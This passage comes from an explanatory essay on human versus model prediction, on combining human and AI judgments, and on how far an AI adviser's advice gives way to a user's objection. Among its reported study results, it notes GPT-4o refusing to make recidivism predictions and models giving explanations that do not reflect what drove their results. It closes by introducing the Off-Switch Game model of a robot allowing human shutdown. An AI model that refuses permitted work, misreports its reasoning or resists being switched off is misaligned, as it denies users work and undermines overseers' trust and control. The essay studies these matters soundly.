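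The researchers then used simple decision trees to sort patients into seven groups that the trees could not divide further. Doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within groups, so the doctors had noticed something that neither the score nor the trees had captured. But adding their decisions to the predictions reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

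One policy in the study followed the doctors in a single group and treated everyone in each of the other groups alike. It caught 97.4% of serious cases and admitted 53.6% of the patients who did not need to stay, compared with 77.0% under the doctors. Most of this improvement came from the score rather than from selective use of judgment, because the simple cut-off at 2 had already reduced unnecessary admissions to about 57%. The policy would also fall short of medical guidelines, which require such rules to catch at least 99% of serious cases.

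### Combining people and language models by confidence

An expert can also help by being confident about cases where a model has low confidence. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, give two conditions under which a team can beat its best member. Each member must be more accurate when more confident, and the members must find different cases difficult.

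Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each. It is sure about 60 and gets 57 of them right, and is unsure about 40 and gets 28 right, for a total of 85. A person gets only 70 right, but is sure about half the questions and right on 90% of those. If the person's confidence and errors are unrelated to the model's, the person will be sure about roughly 20 of the 40 questions the model is unsure about. The person gets 18 of these 20 right and the model gets 14. A team that follows the person on those 20 questions and the model on the rest scores 89, four more than the model alone.

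Both conditions matter here. If the person were right 70% of the time whether sure or not, following the person on questions where the model is unsure would not improve accuracy, because the model also gets 70% of those right. If the person were sure only when the model was also sure, there would be no questions on which to prefer the person.

Yáñez and colleagues estimate how much to trust each member from past cases. In a choice between options A and B, their equation for the probability that A is correct is

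p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ stand for the person's and the model's answers. Each x is positive for A and negative for B, and its size is the stated confidence. The constant b and the weights w₁ and w₂ come from cases with known answers. With b = 0, a weight of 0.5 for the person and a weight of 1 for the model, suppose the model chooses A with confidence 1. If the person chooses B with confidence 1, p is 0.62 and the team answers A. If the person's confidence is 3, p falls to 0.38 and the team answers B. This is close to Meehl's idea of keeping a record of clinicians' confidence, except that the model's confidence counts too.

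They tested the method on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, each made up of a genuine abstract and a version in which an AI had changed the results. The 171 neuroscientists who took part picked the genuine one about 70% of the time. They were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low, 67% when it was moderate and 82% when it was high, according to an earlier version of the paper (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024). The three language models, all from the Llama 2 family, were slightly more accurate overall than the neuroscientists.

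Adding a person improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models, and the improvement was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Adding a person to a single model also helped more than adding a second model, because the same questions tended to be hard for different models. When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only the answers, teams with a person no longer reliably did better.

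Yáñez and colleagues chose the models because they were only a little better than the experts. They accept that a person might have nothing to add to a vastly better model. Llama 2, from 2023, is far weaker than current models, so a person could probably add much less to today's models on this task. The experts also saw the same abstracts as the models, whereas a person with information the model hasn't received could remain useful even if the model were much stronger.

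### Why people misuse what they know

People with useful information often combine it badly with an algorithm's advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 studies that compared people, algorithms, and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16 of them.

People tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and they keep the weights the same from case to case, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) call this *naïve advice weighting* in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

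Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas, and the manager, who has no special information, guesses 60. If the algorithm is right, averaging the two gives 80, which is 20 too low. The next week the algorithm again predicts 100, but the manager knows that roadworks will close the street and correctly expects 50. Averaging gives 75, which is 25 too high. The manager should have followed the algorithm the first week and overridden it the second, but averaged both times.

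Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. People tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, which raised prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, showing people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it worked, reduced error by 25%. People could then see whether a fact was already in the forecast. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and depart from the forecast only because of private information reduced error by 34%.

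How a question is asked can have a similar effect. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), Ibrahim, Kim and Tong suggest asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for what only they know, instead of asking for their own forecast. They prove that this gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors. In the umbrella example, a manager who predicts total sales must also estimate ordinary demand, which the algorithm already does better. Asking only for the effect of the roadworks keeps the manager's errors about ordinary demand out of the forecast.

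People can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray raises the odds of disease from even to four to one, an 80% chance. A radiologist notices the shadow, and an algorithm reports disease because of it. If the radiologist treats the algorithm's report as separate evidence, their estimate rises to 16 to one, or 94%. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own, and also gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own (abstract in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). They concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them share it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes this neglect of overlap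 in a general theory of when AI advice helps and when it harms.

### When an algorithm should withhold its advice

McLaughlin and Spiess argue that an algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation, because even accurate advice can lead people to suppress what they know. Their earlier paper, *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), models a decision-maker who faces an extra penalty for mistakes made against advice, such as a judge who expects blame for releasing someone the algorithm recommended detaining.

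If detaining a harmless person causes a loss c₁ and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss c₂, the judge should release anyone whose risk is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂), which is 50% when the losses are equal. An extra loss d for releasing a dangerous person against advice lowers the limit to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + d). If d is twice as large as each of the other losses, the limit is 25%. A judge who has considered the advice and everything else, and puts the risk at 30%, will then detain a defendant whom it would be better to release. If the advice in uncertain cases is neutral, such as "don't know", there is no extra loss and the judge can act on private information.

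In their later paper, McLaughlin and Spiess tested several kinds of advice on 1,083 people in a hiring game. Each person decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, knowing only the role the applicant had applied for. The algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of those in communications. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the personality type alone would have been right 76% of the time.

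| Advice | What the algorithm recommended | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject type A, hire the rest | 76.2% |
| Withheld in some cases | Reject A, hire D and E, no advice on B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary | Reject A and E, hire the rest | 81.6% |
| Complementary, withheld in some cases | Reject A and E, hire D, no advice on B and C | 80.1% |

Withholding advice on types B and C worked better than giving the most accurate prediction for every applicant, because people could hire the engineers and sales applicants of those types and reject the rest instead of hiring them all. The most successful advice covered every type but changed the recommendation for type E to reject. At least half of all type E applicants were good, but fewer than half of those in sales and communications were. Recommending rejection was safe because people already knew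 to hire engineers and often ignored the advice for them. On this evidence, designing advice around what people don't know is at least as useful as withholding advice.

The last option in the table would have been best for a perfectly rational person, but participants did no better with it than with the simpler complementary advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that its complexity hurt. Participants also had unusually good conditions for using their knowledge, because they were told exactly what information the algorithm had and how role and type determined ability.

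Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* and reached a different conclusion. The best policy they found lets the AI decide when it is confident and gives uncertain cases to people, who also see the AI's full prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. They think people responded weakly to the AI mainly because people were overconfident in their own information. Both studies support using human judgment where the algorithm is uncertain, but they differ on whether people should see its estimate there. The answer probably depends on whether people in a given setting tend to defer too much or too little.

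### What these tests require

The tests need repeated cases, recorded outcomes and an agreed measure of success. A disagreement about one person's life usually doesn't fully meet any of these requirements.

The user who turns down a job in another city may face such a choice only once or twice. Smaller forecasts recur, such as whether the user will finish a report by Friday, and an AI with memory could record whether it or the user was right. For bigger decisions, a company could pool the cases of thousands of users who rejected similar advice, much as the clinic pooled its 40 marked patients. That would show whether objections of a certain kind tend to be informative, but it could not test this user's judgment separately.

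Also, if the user stays, nobody learns how the move would have gone. In the bail study, the nearly random assignment of defendants to strict and lenient judges helped with a similar problem. McLaughlin and Spiess discuss varying recommendations at random, which could help here too, but few users would want a company to randomize advice about whether to move. Advice can also change the result it predicts, for instance when a user moves reluctantly and makes little effort to settle in. Alur and colleagues exclude such situations from their method.

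The hardest requirement to meet is an agreed measure of the outcome. Emergency-room researchers can decide in advance that death or urgent surgery counts as a bad outcome, but no similar outcome can show how much weight someone should give to old friends compared with a salary. A company could ask users a year later whether they were glad they stayed or left, but people may grow used to whatever they chose, and those who stayed for their friends may judge the year by a different standard from those who left for the money.

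## How well language models predict individual people

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous quantity of writing to continue text. It combines facts by calculation, as Meehl's formula does, but nobody has fitted a general-purpose model to the outcomes of past cases like the one at hand. Its predictions about parolees or patients draw on what people have written about them, so in this respect it resembles a clinician who has read very widely but never followed up a patient.

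A language model can also read a case described in ordinary words, so it can use the fact that Professor Glotz has broken his leg, however someone phrases it. The common knowledge that made Meehl trust this exception is easy to find in writing. A language model might therefore be as steady as a formula and still notice exceptions as a clinician would, but it might equally weigh ordinary facts unevenly, as clinicians do, and lack a clinician's contact with the person.

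### Parole hearings

Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked for each person's risk of rearrest. They compared the answers with predictions from a machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases, with 91 variables from administrative records. GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) predicted rearrest better than that model, although it had not been trained on arrest outcomes for this task.

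What people say in interviews and hearings has seldom helped human judges predict their behaviour. Interviews did not measurably improve the predictions of Pennsylvania's parole staff or Sarbin's counsellors, but GPT-5 predicted well when given a record of what people said at their hearings.

However, the two methods had different information. GPT-5 may have done better because the transcripts contain useful facts that the 91 variables leave out, or because it combined the facts better. Giving GPT-5 only the 91 variables would help separate these explanations. Someone could also rate each transcript, for instance on how realistic the prisoner's plans are, and add the ratings to the trained model. If the transcripts were GPT-5's main advantage, the trained model should then do about as well. GPT-5's own risk estimate could also be added as a 92nd variable, as Wittman's scale included a psychiatrist's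 opinion.

The sample is also small. If police rearrested a third of the 113 people, a method with a true AUC of 0.70 could easily score from 0.59 to 0.81. Testing both methods on the same people makes the comparison more precise than that range suggests. But GPT-5 was the best of seven language models, and the top model's lead is usually partly luck. Comparing the methods again on a second set of hearings would show how much of the lead was luck.

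GPT-5 also gave reasons for its predictions, which a formula cannot do, but Laqueur and Copus found that these reasons did not reliably explain the predictions. Suppose the model rates a prisoner as low risk and cites a job offer from his brother-in-law. If the offer then falls through, the parole board cannot tell whether the prediction should change, because the offer may have had little effect on it.

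Unreliable reasons also make it harder to decide when to override a model's forecast. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people use a forecast better when they can see which facts went into it, and a language model that lists its reasons appears to offer the same help. But if the list is wrong, a user may adjust the forecast for a fact the model already used, or fail to adjust for one it listed but did not use.

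### Why earlier results were worse

Older language models did poorly at predicting reoffending. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) compared them with people and with conventional prediction models. According to Zhang and Coston's summary in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), the language models generally did worse, and instructions meant to reduce bias had unintended effects on their predictions. GPT-4o sometimes declined to predict at all. In one response, about a man charged with drug possession who had two earlier convictions, it refused to consider his age and called the remaining information insufficient.

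Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) had a similar problem with GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller and older models, in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*. They gave the model the records of 1,003 people arrested on drug-related charges in Washington, DC, and asked whether each would reoffend. It predicted that none would, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

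Lowe and colleagues then showed the model two defendants at a time and asked which was more likely to reoffend. They presented every pair in both orders because the model slightly favoured whichever person came first. Counting how often it chose each defendant gave a usable risk score, but the score did not significantly improve on predictions from the recorded facts alone. In its one-sentence explanations, the model mostly cited earlier arrests and convictions, and its scores did follow those facts. Earlier arrests and convictions predict reoffending in many studies, but they did not in this sample, where even the best predictor, age, was weak.

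A well-read clinician might make the same mistake in an unfamiliar clinic. The language model could use only the general pattern among defendants. A formula fitted to the Washington records would have used the outcomes of these particular defendants, and so would have given the criminal record little weight.

The same model did much better when it was given text. Lowe and colleagues gave it the abstracts of 1,248 scientific papers from five journals, again in pairs, and asked which paper would be cited more. Its scores correlated at .34 to .51 with citation counts three years after publication. A paper's quality may be easier to judge from its abstract than a defendant's future is from a court file. Still, this result and the parole study both suggest that language models are most useful where the facts come as text. In further support, Zhang and Coston cite a study of housing placements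 in which training a language model further on summaries of outreach workers' notes could improve its accuracy.

Fitted models have outperformed language models when records are structured and past cases are plentiful. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues compared language models with machine-learning models trained on a hospital's own electronic records. The locally trained models predicted patients' outcomes better.

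### What general knowledge is worth

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a measure of what a language model already knows about a prediction task. They ask how many past cases an ordinary algorithm would need in order to predict as well as the language model does with none. If e(N) is the algorithm's average error after training on N cases, and e(LLM) is the language model's error, the *equivalent sample size* is

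N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(LLM).

Suppose a language model's average error is 0.20. An algorithm's error is 0.24 when trained on 100 cases and first falls to 0.20 at 500. The language model's knowledge is then equivalent to 500 training cases. With more data than that, the algorithm is the better choice.

Gao and colleagues turned each person's record in a large American household survey into a short description, for example a married 37-year-old man in Tennessee with one child, 14 years of education and a job in engineering. They then asked language models to answer questions as that person, such as whether he owned or rented his home. To limit the chance that a model had already seen the answers, they used open models whose training had a documented end date.

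The language model predicted home ownership about as well as an algorithm trained on roughly 600 cases, but it predicted hourly wages only about as well as one trained on 20. An algorithm trained on 20 workers can do little more than guess the average wage, so the language model evidently had little information about why some of these workers earned more than others. The figures depend on the model, the wording of the request and the competing algorithm, so a newer model might score much higher. Still, the difference between the two tasks is a reason not to judge how well a model predicts one thing about people from how well it predicts another.

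For many of the decisions people bring to an AI, there are no past cases to fit a statistical model to. For example, nobody has data on how people with a particular user's job, friends and family fared after moving to another city. In these situations, even knowledge that is only as informative as 20 past cases is better than nothing, but it would not justify much confidence when the user objects.

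Where large datasets exist, a simple regression can predict more accurately than a language model. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) used survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries. A regression and four language models predicted each person's life satisfaction, on a scale that runs up to 10, from facts such as income, health, education and country. The regression was off by 1.37 points on average, and the language models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) were off by between 1.57 and 1.80. The largest gap, about 0.4 points, is similar to the effect of losing a job or getting married on life satisfaction.

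All the methods did worst on people who were dissatisfied with their lives, for whom a good forecast would matter most. The language models did especially badly on this group.

The language models broadly identified which facts go with a satisfying life but weighted several of them wrongly. They gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people felt they had, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three of the four models also greatly overestimated how much education mattered after accounting for income and similar facts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this partly to how often people write about education as a mark of success.

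Dawes's work on rough weights suggests that errors like these should do little harm to correlations, which depend on how well a method orders people, as long as the directions are right. The life-satisfaction study instead measured the distance between prediction and answer, so a method that orders people well can still have large errors if it places a whole country too high. The language models made this mistake. After allowing for income, health and other personal facts, the actual differences between countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. In the models' predictions, they mostly stayed within half a point in either direction, even though the models were given each person's country. These are errors about base rates, which a regression estimates by averaging the answers from each country.

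The regression also had data on about 51,000 people from the same survey to learn from, while the language models had none. When the researchers gave a model findings from countries it had predicted badly, its predictions improved substantially, though a gap remained. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026, so we can't infer much about current models from the size of the gap.

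### Five hundred answers about one person

None of these studies gave a model much information about any one person. A *digital twin*, by contrast, is a language model that is given a detailed record of a real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans, each based on the person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and background. The questions took people almost two and a half hours to answer. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, and Peng and colleagues compared each person's answers with their twin's on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a particular job.

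*Accuracy* in this study is 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is one sixth of the range and the accuracy is 0.833. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each question. They repeated the analysis with less information and with random answers.

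| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

By the first measure, hundreds of personal answers hardly improved the predictions. The difference between 0.748 and 0.746 could easily be chance. Most of the improvement over random answers, 0.105 out of 0.119, came from knowing how people generally answer, and most of the rest came from demographics.

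But this measure is not very sensitive to individual differences. If people's answers are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, someone who always predicts 0.5 will be off by 0.25 on average and have an accuracy of 0.75, without knowing anything about anybody. The correlation is more informative because it shows whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that did. The full record clearly improved the correlation, which was 0.197 compared with 0.145 for demographics.

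The improvement is real but small. If answers followed a bell curve, a twin with a correlation of 0.197 would correctly identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% using demographics alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins may mostly have reproduced the tendencies of demographic groups. An AI adviser with a long history of conversations with a user will therefore not necessarily give advice that fits that user much better than advice for someone of the same age, income and politics.

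So much information may have helped so little because the 500 answers had little bearing on the new questions, in which case no method could have gained much from them. Or the model may have failed to use the relevant information in them. Fitting a conventional model to the same answers would help to show which explanation is right. People's past answers also don't perfectly predict their later ones. An earlier study of these twins, which Peng and colleagues describe, reported an accuracy of 72%, which was 88% of the roughly 82% accuracy with which people repeated their own answers.

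Some published figures for digital twins look much better because they measure something else. One earlier study built twins from two-hour interviews and reported high correlations across questions for each person. Almost everyone would rate burglary as worse than jaywalking, so a twin of the average citizen would agree with almost any individual on that order, simply because people have such views in common. To test whether a model can predict how people differ, researchers have to compare its predictions with different people's answers to the same question, as Peng and colleagues did.

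Newer models have produced broadly similar results. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used the earlier answers from the same group of Americans to test six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy across 17 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. V4-Flash matched 11 of 16 known effects of experiments on groups of people, compared with seven for two earlier versions of DeepSeek, but those earlier versions were the most accurate of the six models at predicting individuals.

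The relevance of the facts mattered more than their number. When Zhang and Ma had digital twins predict people's personality scores, a selection of closely related answers worked nearly as well as the full record, and occasionally better. Demographics alone did worse. This fits Iakovlev and Liang's finding that extra details add little when nobody knows what they mean.

The twins were also too sensible. In one vaccine scenario, roughly 45% of people usually refuse the vaccine, but the twins' refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across the five models for which Zhang and Ma report rates. Peng and colleagues also list excessive rationality among their twins' distortions. A model with this bias is likely to underestimate how often people want something other than what it would recommend.

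### Whether the same case gets the same answer

Inconsistency was one of the main reasons human experts predicted less accurately than formulas, and language models can be inconsistent too. They usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) measured this with records of homeless households in St Louis. A model read two households' answers to an intake questionnaire and chose which household should have priority for intensive housing support. The researchers combined many such choices into a ranking, then repeated the process. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings.

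| Households | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | .25 | .48 |
| 698 families | .13 | .28 |
| 561 young people | .20 | .03 |

A ranking that changes this much cannot be accurate. In standard measurement theory, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's correlation with a repeat measurement. For Llama's ranking of families, that limit is √.13, or about .36, no matter how much the model has learned about homelessness.

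Averaging repeated judgments is easier with a language model than with a person, because the model can judge the same family ten times with no memory of its earlier attempts, which a caseworker cannot do. If the ten rankings differed only through random error, their average would have a correlation of about .59 with the average of ten more, which would raise the limit on accuracy from .36 to .77. Averaging removes random variation, as Dawes's equations did when they replaced the judges they copied, but it does not correct errors that the model makes every time.

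The rankings were also almost unrelated to the scores that St Louis used to set priorities. This is weaker evidence against the models, because the official scores poorly predicted which families and young people caseworkers went on to help. Privacy rules also limited the researchers to two small models that could run on their own computers. In a separate test with ten published pairs of households, larger models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly repeated their choice when shown the same pair again. They were less consistent across pairs, sometimes favouring the household in greater need and sometimes the one more likely to do well.

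Language models can be more consistent than people when given a fixed list of factors to consider. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* describes a pilot study in which human assessors and language models rated invented offenders using the HCR-20, a structured guide to assessing violence risk. The models agreed with one another more than the human assessors did. They also gave higher risk scores and put more emphasis on fixed facts about the offender's past. Because the offenders were invented, the study couldn't test whose assessments were more accurate. Models trained on similar text may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

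The most recent models showed a different kind of inconsistency. In Poland, a board decides whether a disabled person needs constant or long-term care from someone else. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave fictional cases involving conditions such as autism and ADHD to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6-27B. Each assessor rated how well a person functioned and then decided whether the person needed care. Neither the experts nor the models showed a significant relationship between ratings and decisions, although one would expect assessors who gave lower ratings to approve care more often.

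With so few assessors, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Its clearer finding is that physicians and psychologists interpreted the law differently. The law refers to people who cannot meet their "basic life needs" without help. Most physicians took this to mean eating, dressing and moving about, while most psychologists also included communication and relationships. The psychologists approved care more often than the physicians, although the two groups rated people's functioning similarly. Most of the language models used the narrower definition, and they approved care about as often as the physicians. Better prediction would not settle which definition is right, because that depends on which needs a society thinks it should meet.

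Wodziński and colleagues also gave the models and the experts a questionnaire about their willingness to admit error. The models averaged 41 out of 45 and the experts 29. Higher scores did not go with more coherent decisions, so an AI's modest tone can't replace a record of how often it is right.

### Letting the model write the rule

A language model can write a statistical rule, with weights estimated from data, instead of weighing cases one by one. This would combine the model's general knowledge with the consistency of the actuarial method if the model set up the problem correctly. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra, could set up such problems correctly for decisions in child welfare, healthcare and employment.

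Past decisions had shaped the recorded outcomes, as they had in the bail studies. Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients will deteriorate under ordinary care. Some past patients did well only because they received intensive care. A rule trained on everyone's outcomes will treat similar patients as low risk, and the hospital may then withhold the intensive care they need. The remedy is to train the rule only on patients who received ordinary care, or to also give extra weight to those among them who resemble the intensive-care patients. Either version assumes that the records include every factor that influenced both the choice of care and the outcome.

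Without a hint, the first six models that Zhang and Coston tested never solved this problem in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models solved it in 23% of their child-welfare responses, 2% of their healthcare responses and 78% of their employment responses. When told how past decisions had affected outcomes, the newer models nearly always solved it. So they were able to solve the problem, but often did not recognise it without the hint.

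In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the written explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not correct it. As with GPT-5's reasons for its parole predictions, the explanation was a poor guide to what determined the result. People may not catch such errors. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI assistant's randomly assigned preference in 86% of choices about how to set up an analysis.

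### Average accuracy and rare facts

Nearly all of this evidence measures how well models predict on average, which is a separate ability from using a rare fact correctly. If one parole hearing in a hundred contained a fact as decisive as a broken leg, the 113 transcripts would include about one such hearing. GPT-5 could have missed that fact and still beaten the trained model, and recognising it would barely have improved GPT-5's overall results.

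A better test would show a model the same case twice with one fact changed. Wodziński and colleagues did this with changes that should not matter. They moved the bad news to the beginning of a case description, or replaced a neutral or cheerful photograph with an unhappy one. Neither the models nor the experts changed their answers significantly. The changes may have been too subtle to affect anyone, but a good judge of exceptions must also ignore irrelevant details.

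A model must also respond by the right amount to details that do matter. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave their four models made-up research on fictional traits, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion, that linked one trait to higher life satisfaction and the other to lower. GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemma changed their predictions accordingly, so they could use a new fact once they had been told what it meant. But they also changed their predictions for traits the research had not covered, according to how similar the wording was. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions moved in the same direction, but not significantly. Judging by similarity could easily go wrong with exceptions, because a sprained wrist sounds similar to a broken leg but would not usually keep someone from going to the cinema.

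Ranking models by average accuracy could favour the wrong one for a user with a good reason to disagree. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for advice and ten of them mention a fact that should reverse the usual answer. One model answers 80% of the ordinary cases correctly and none of the exceptions, for a total of 792. Another answers 78% of the ordinary cases and all ten exceptions correctly, for a total of about 782, so it ranks lower even though it is the better model for those ten people.

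## How much weight a user's contrary wish should carry

A user's objection is evidence about which option is better for them. How far it should move an AI's estimate depends on how often users object when the AI is wrong and how often they object when it is right. In the job offer example, the AI recommends moving (option A), which is better for 80% of users like this one, but the user wants to stay (option B).

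Staying is better for 200 of every 1,000 such users. Suppose 70% of these 200 ask to stay, and 30% of the other 800 do too. Then 140 + 240 = 380 users ask to stay, and staying is better for 140 of them. A user's wish to stay therefore raises the chance that staying is better from 20% to 37%, so the AI should be less sure of its advice but should not reverse it. If users were better judges, and 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second asked to stay, the chance would be 180 in 260, or 69%, and the AI should side with the user.

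The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The first wish has a ratio of 70/30, or 2.3, and the second has a ratio of 9. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds. The odds that staying is better start at 1 to 4, so if the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the wish should prevail only when its ratio exceeds 4.

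A fact can have a much higher ratio than a wish alone. Suppose 25% of the users for whom staying is better have a seriously ill parent nearby, compared with 0.5% of the others. The ratio is 50, and learning of the illness raises the chance that staying is better to 93%. Checking the fact helps, because some reports may be wrong. If 2% of users whose parents are well also reported a serious illness, perhaps because they mistook a minor illness for a serious one, the ratio would fall to about 11 and the chance to 73%.

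The table shows how the same evidence affects a more accurate AI.

| What the user offers | Likelihood ratio | Chance the user is right if the AI starts at 80% | Chance the user is right if the AI starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| A wish (70% against 30%) | 2.3 | 37% | 11% |
| A better-informed wish (90% against 10%) | 9 | 69% | 32% |
| A checkable fact | 50 | 93% | 72% |

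### What average accuracy leaves out

The AI's average accuracy gives only the starting odds that its advice is right. Whether the user's wish should change that advice also depends on how informative this kind of wish is from this kind of person. Suppose users are right 70% of the time overall, but 90% on questions about their own families and 65% on everything else. An AI that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question should yield on family questions and hold to its advice on the rest. If it used the 70% average for both, it would overrule users about their own families, where they are right more often than it is.

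Meehl and Rosen (1955) applied similar reasoning to psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, arguing that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone. The weaker wish does not meet this standard, because recommending a move to all 1,000 users is right 800 times, while giving every user what they ask for is right 140 + 560 = 700 times. When the users are better informed, giving them what they ask for is right 900 times.

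Developers face the same problem when they train language models on people's preferences. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer infers from their choices what they value. The standard model assumes that a person picks the better of two options with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much better it is and β, the *rationality parameter*, is how reliably people choose what they value more. Under this model, a choice has a likelihood ratio of e^(βd). If βd is 0.85, people choose correctly 70% of the time and the ratio is 2.3. Doubling β raises these figures to 84% and 5.4, which is enough to reverse the advice about the job.

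β represents how reliably a person chooses the better option, and developers usually set one value for all feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary with context, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) estimates a separate value for each expert. An expert who chooses at random gets a value near zero. One who reliably prefers the worse option gets a negative value, so their choices count as evidence for the option they rejected. An AI adviser needs both refinements, since the same person may judge a question about friends well and a question about pensions badly.

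Once the user explains the wish, the AI should weigh the explanation and give the wish itself little extra weight. If the user wants to stay only because of the father's illness, multiplying 2.3 by 50 counts the illness twice. If the wish rests only on a mistaken belief about rents, it is no longer a reason to doubt the advice, and the chance that staying is better returns to about 20%.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

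As with a judge's decision to release or detain a defendant, the threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let m be the cost of moving when staying was better, and s the cost of staying when moving was better. If p is the chance that staying is better, the AI should favour staying when

p > s / (s + m),

which, with starting odds of 1 to 4, means a likelihood ratio above 4s/m.

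If a mistaken move would be twice as bad, because the user would have to sell a house, the required ratio falls to 2 and even the weaker wish is enough. If instead the user's present employer is about to close, so that staying by mistake would be three times as bad as moving by mistake, the required ratio rises to 12. The better-informed wish is then no longer enough, though the illness would still be decisive.

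An AI can also ask a question before choosing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) analyses a similar choice, in which a doctor can withhold treatment, test first, or treat at once. It derives two thresholds for the probability of disease, and testing is worthwhile only between them. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

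The same calculation works for the job offer. Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad, and asking about the user's reasons takes enough time and patience to be 5% as bad as a mistake. If the answer always revealed the better option, the AI should ask whenever the chance that staying is better lies between 5% and 95%. If the answer indicated the better option only 80% of the time, the range would shrink to between 25% and 75%. The AI would then recommend moving without asking if the chance were 20%, ask if it were 37% or 69%, and accept the user's choice if it were 93%. So a wish too weak to change the AI's recommendation can still be a good reason to ask.

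*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) models a robot that can ask a human to confirm a command. As the human's error rate rises, the robot may at first ask more often, because the command is more likely to be a mistake. Beyond a certain point it asks less often, because the human is also more likely to reject a correct command.

### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an AI safety paper, examines when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. In its model, a robot is considering an action worth u to a human. The human knows u, but the robot knows only the probability of each possible value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0, and the robot's only aim is to get as much value for the human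 as possible.

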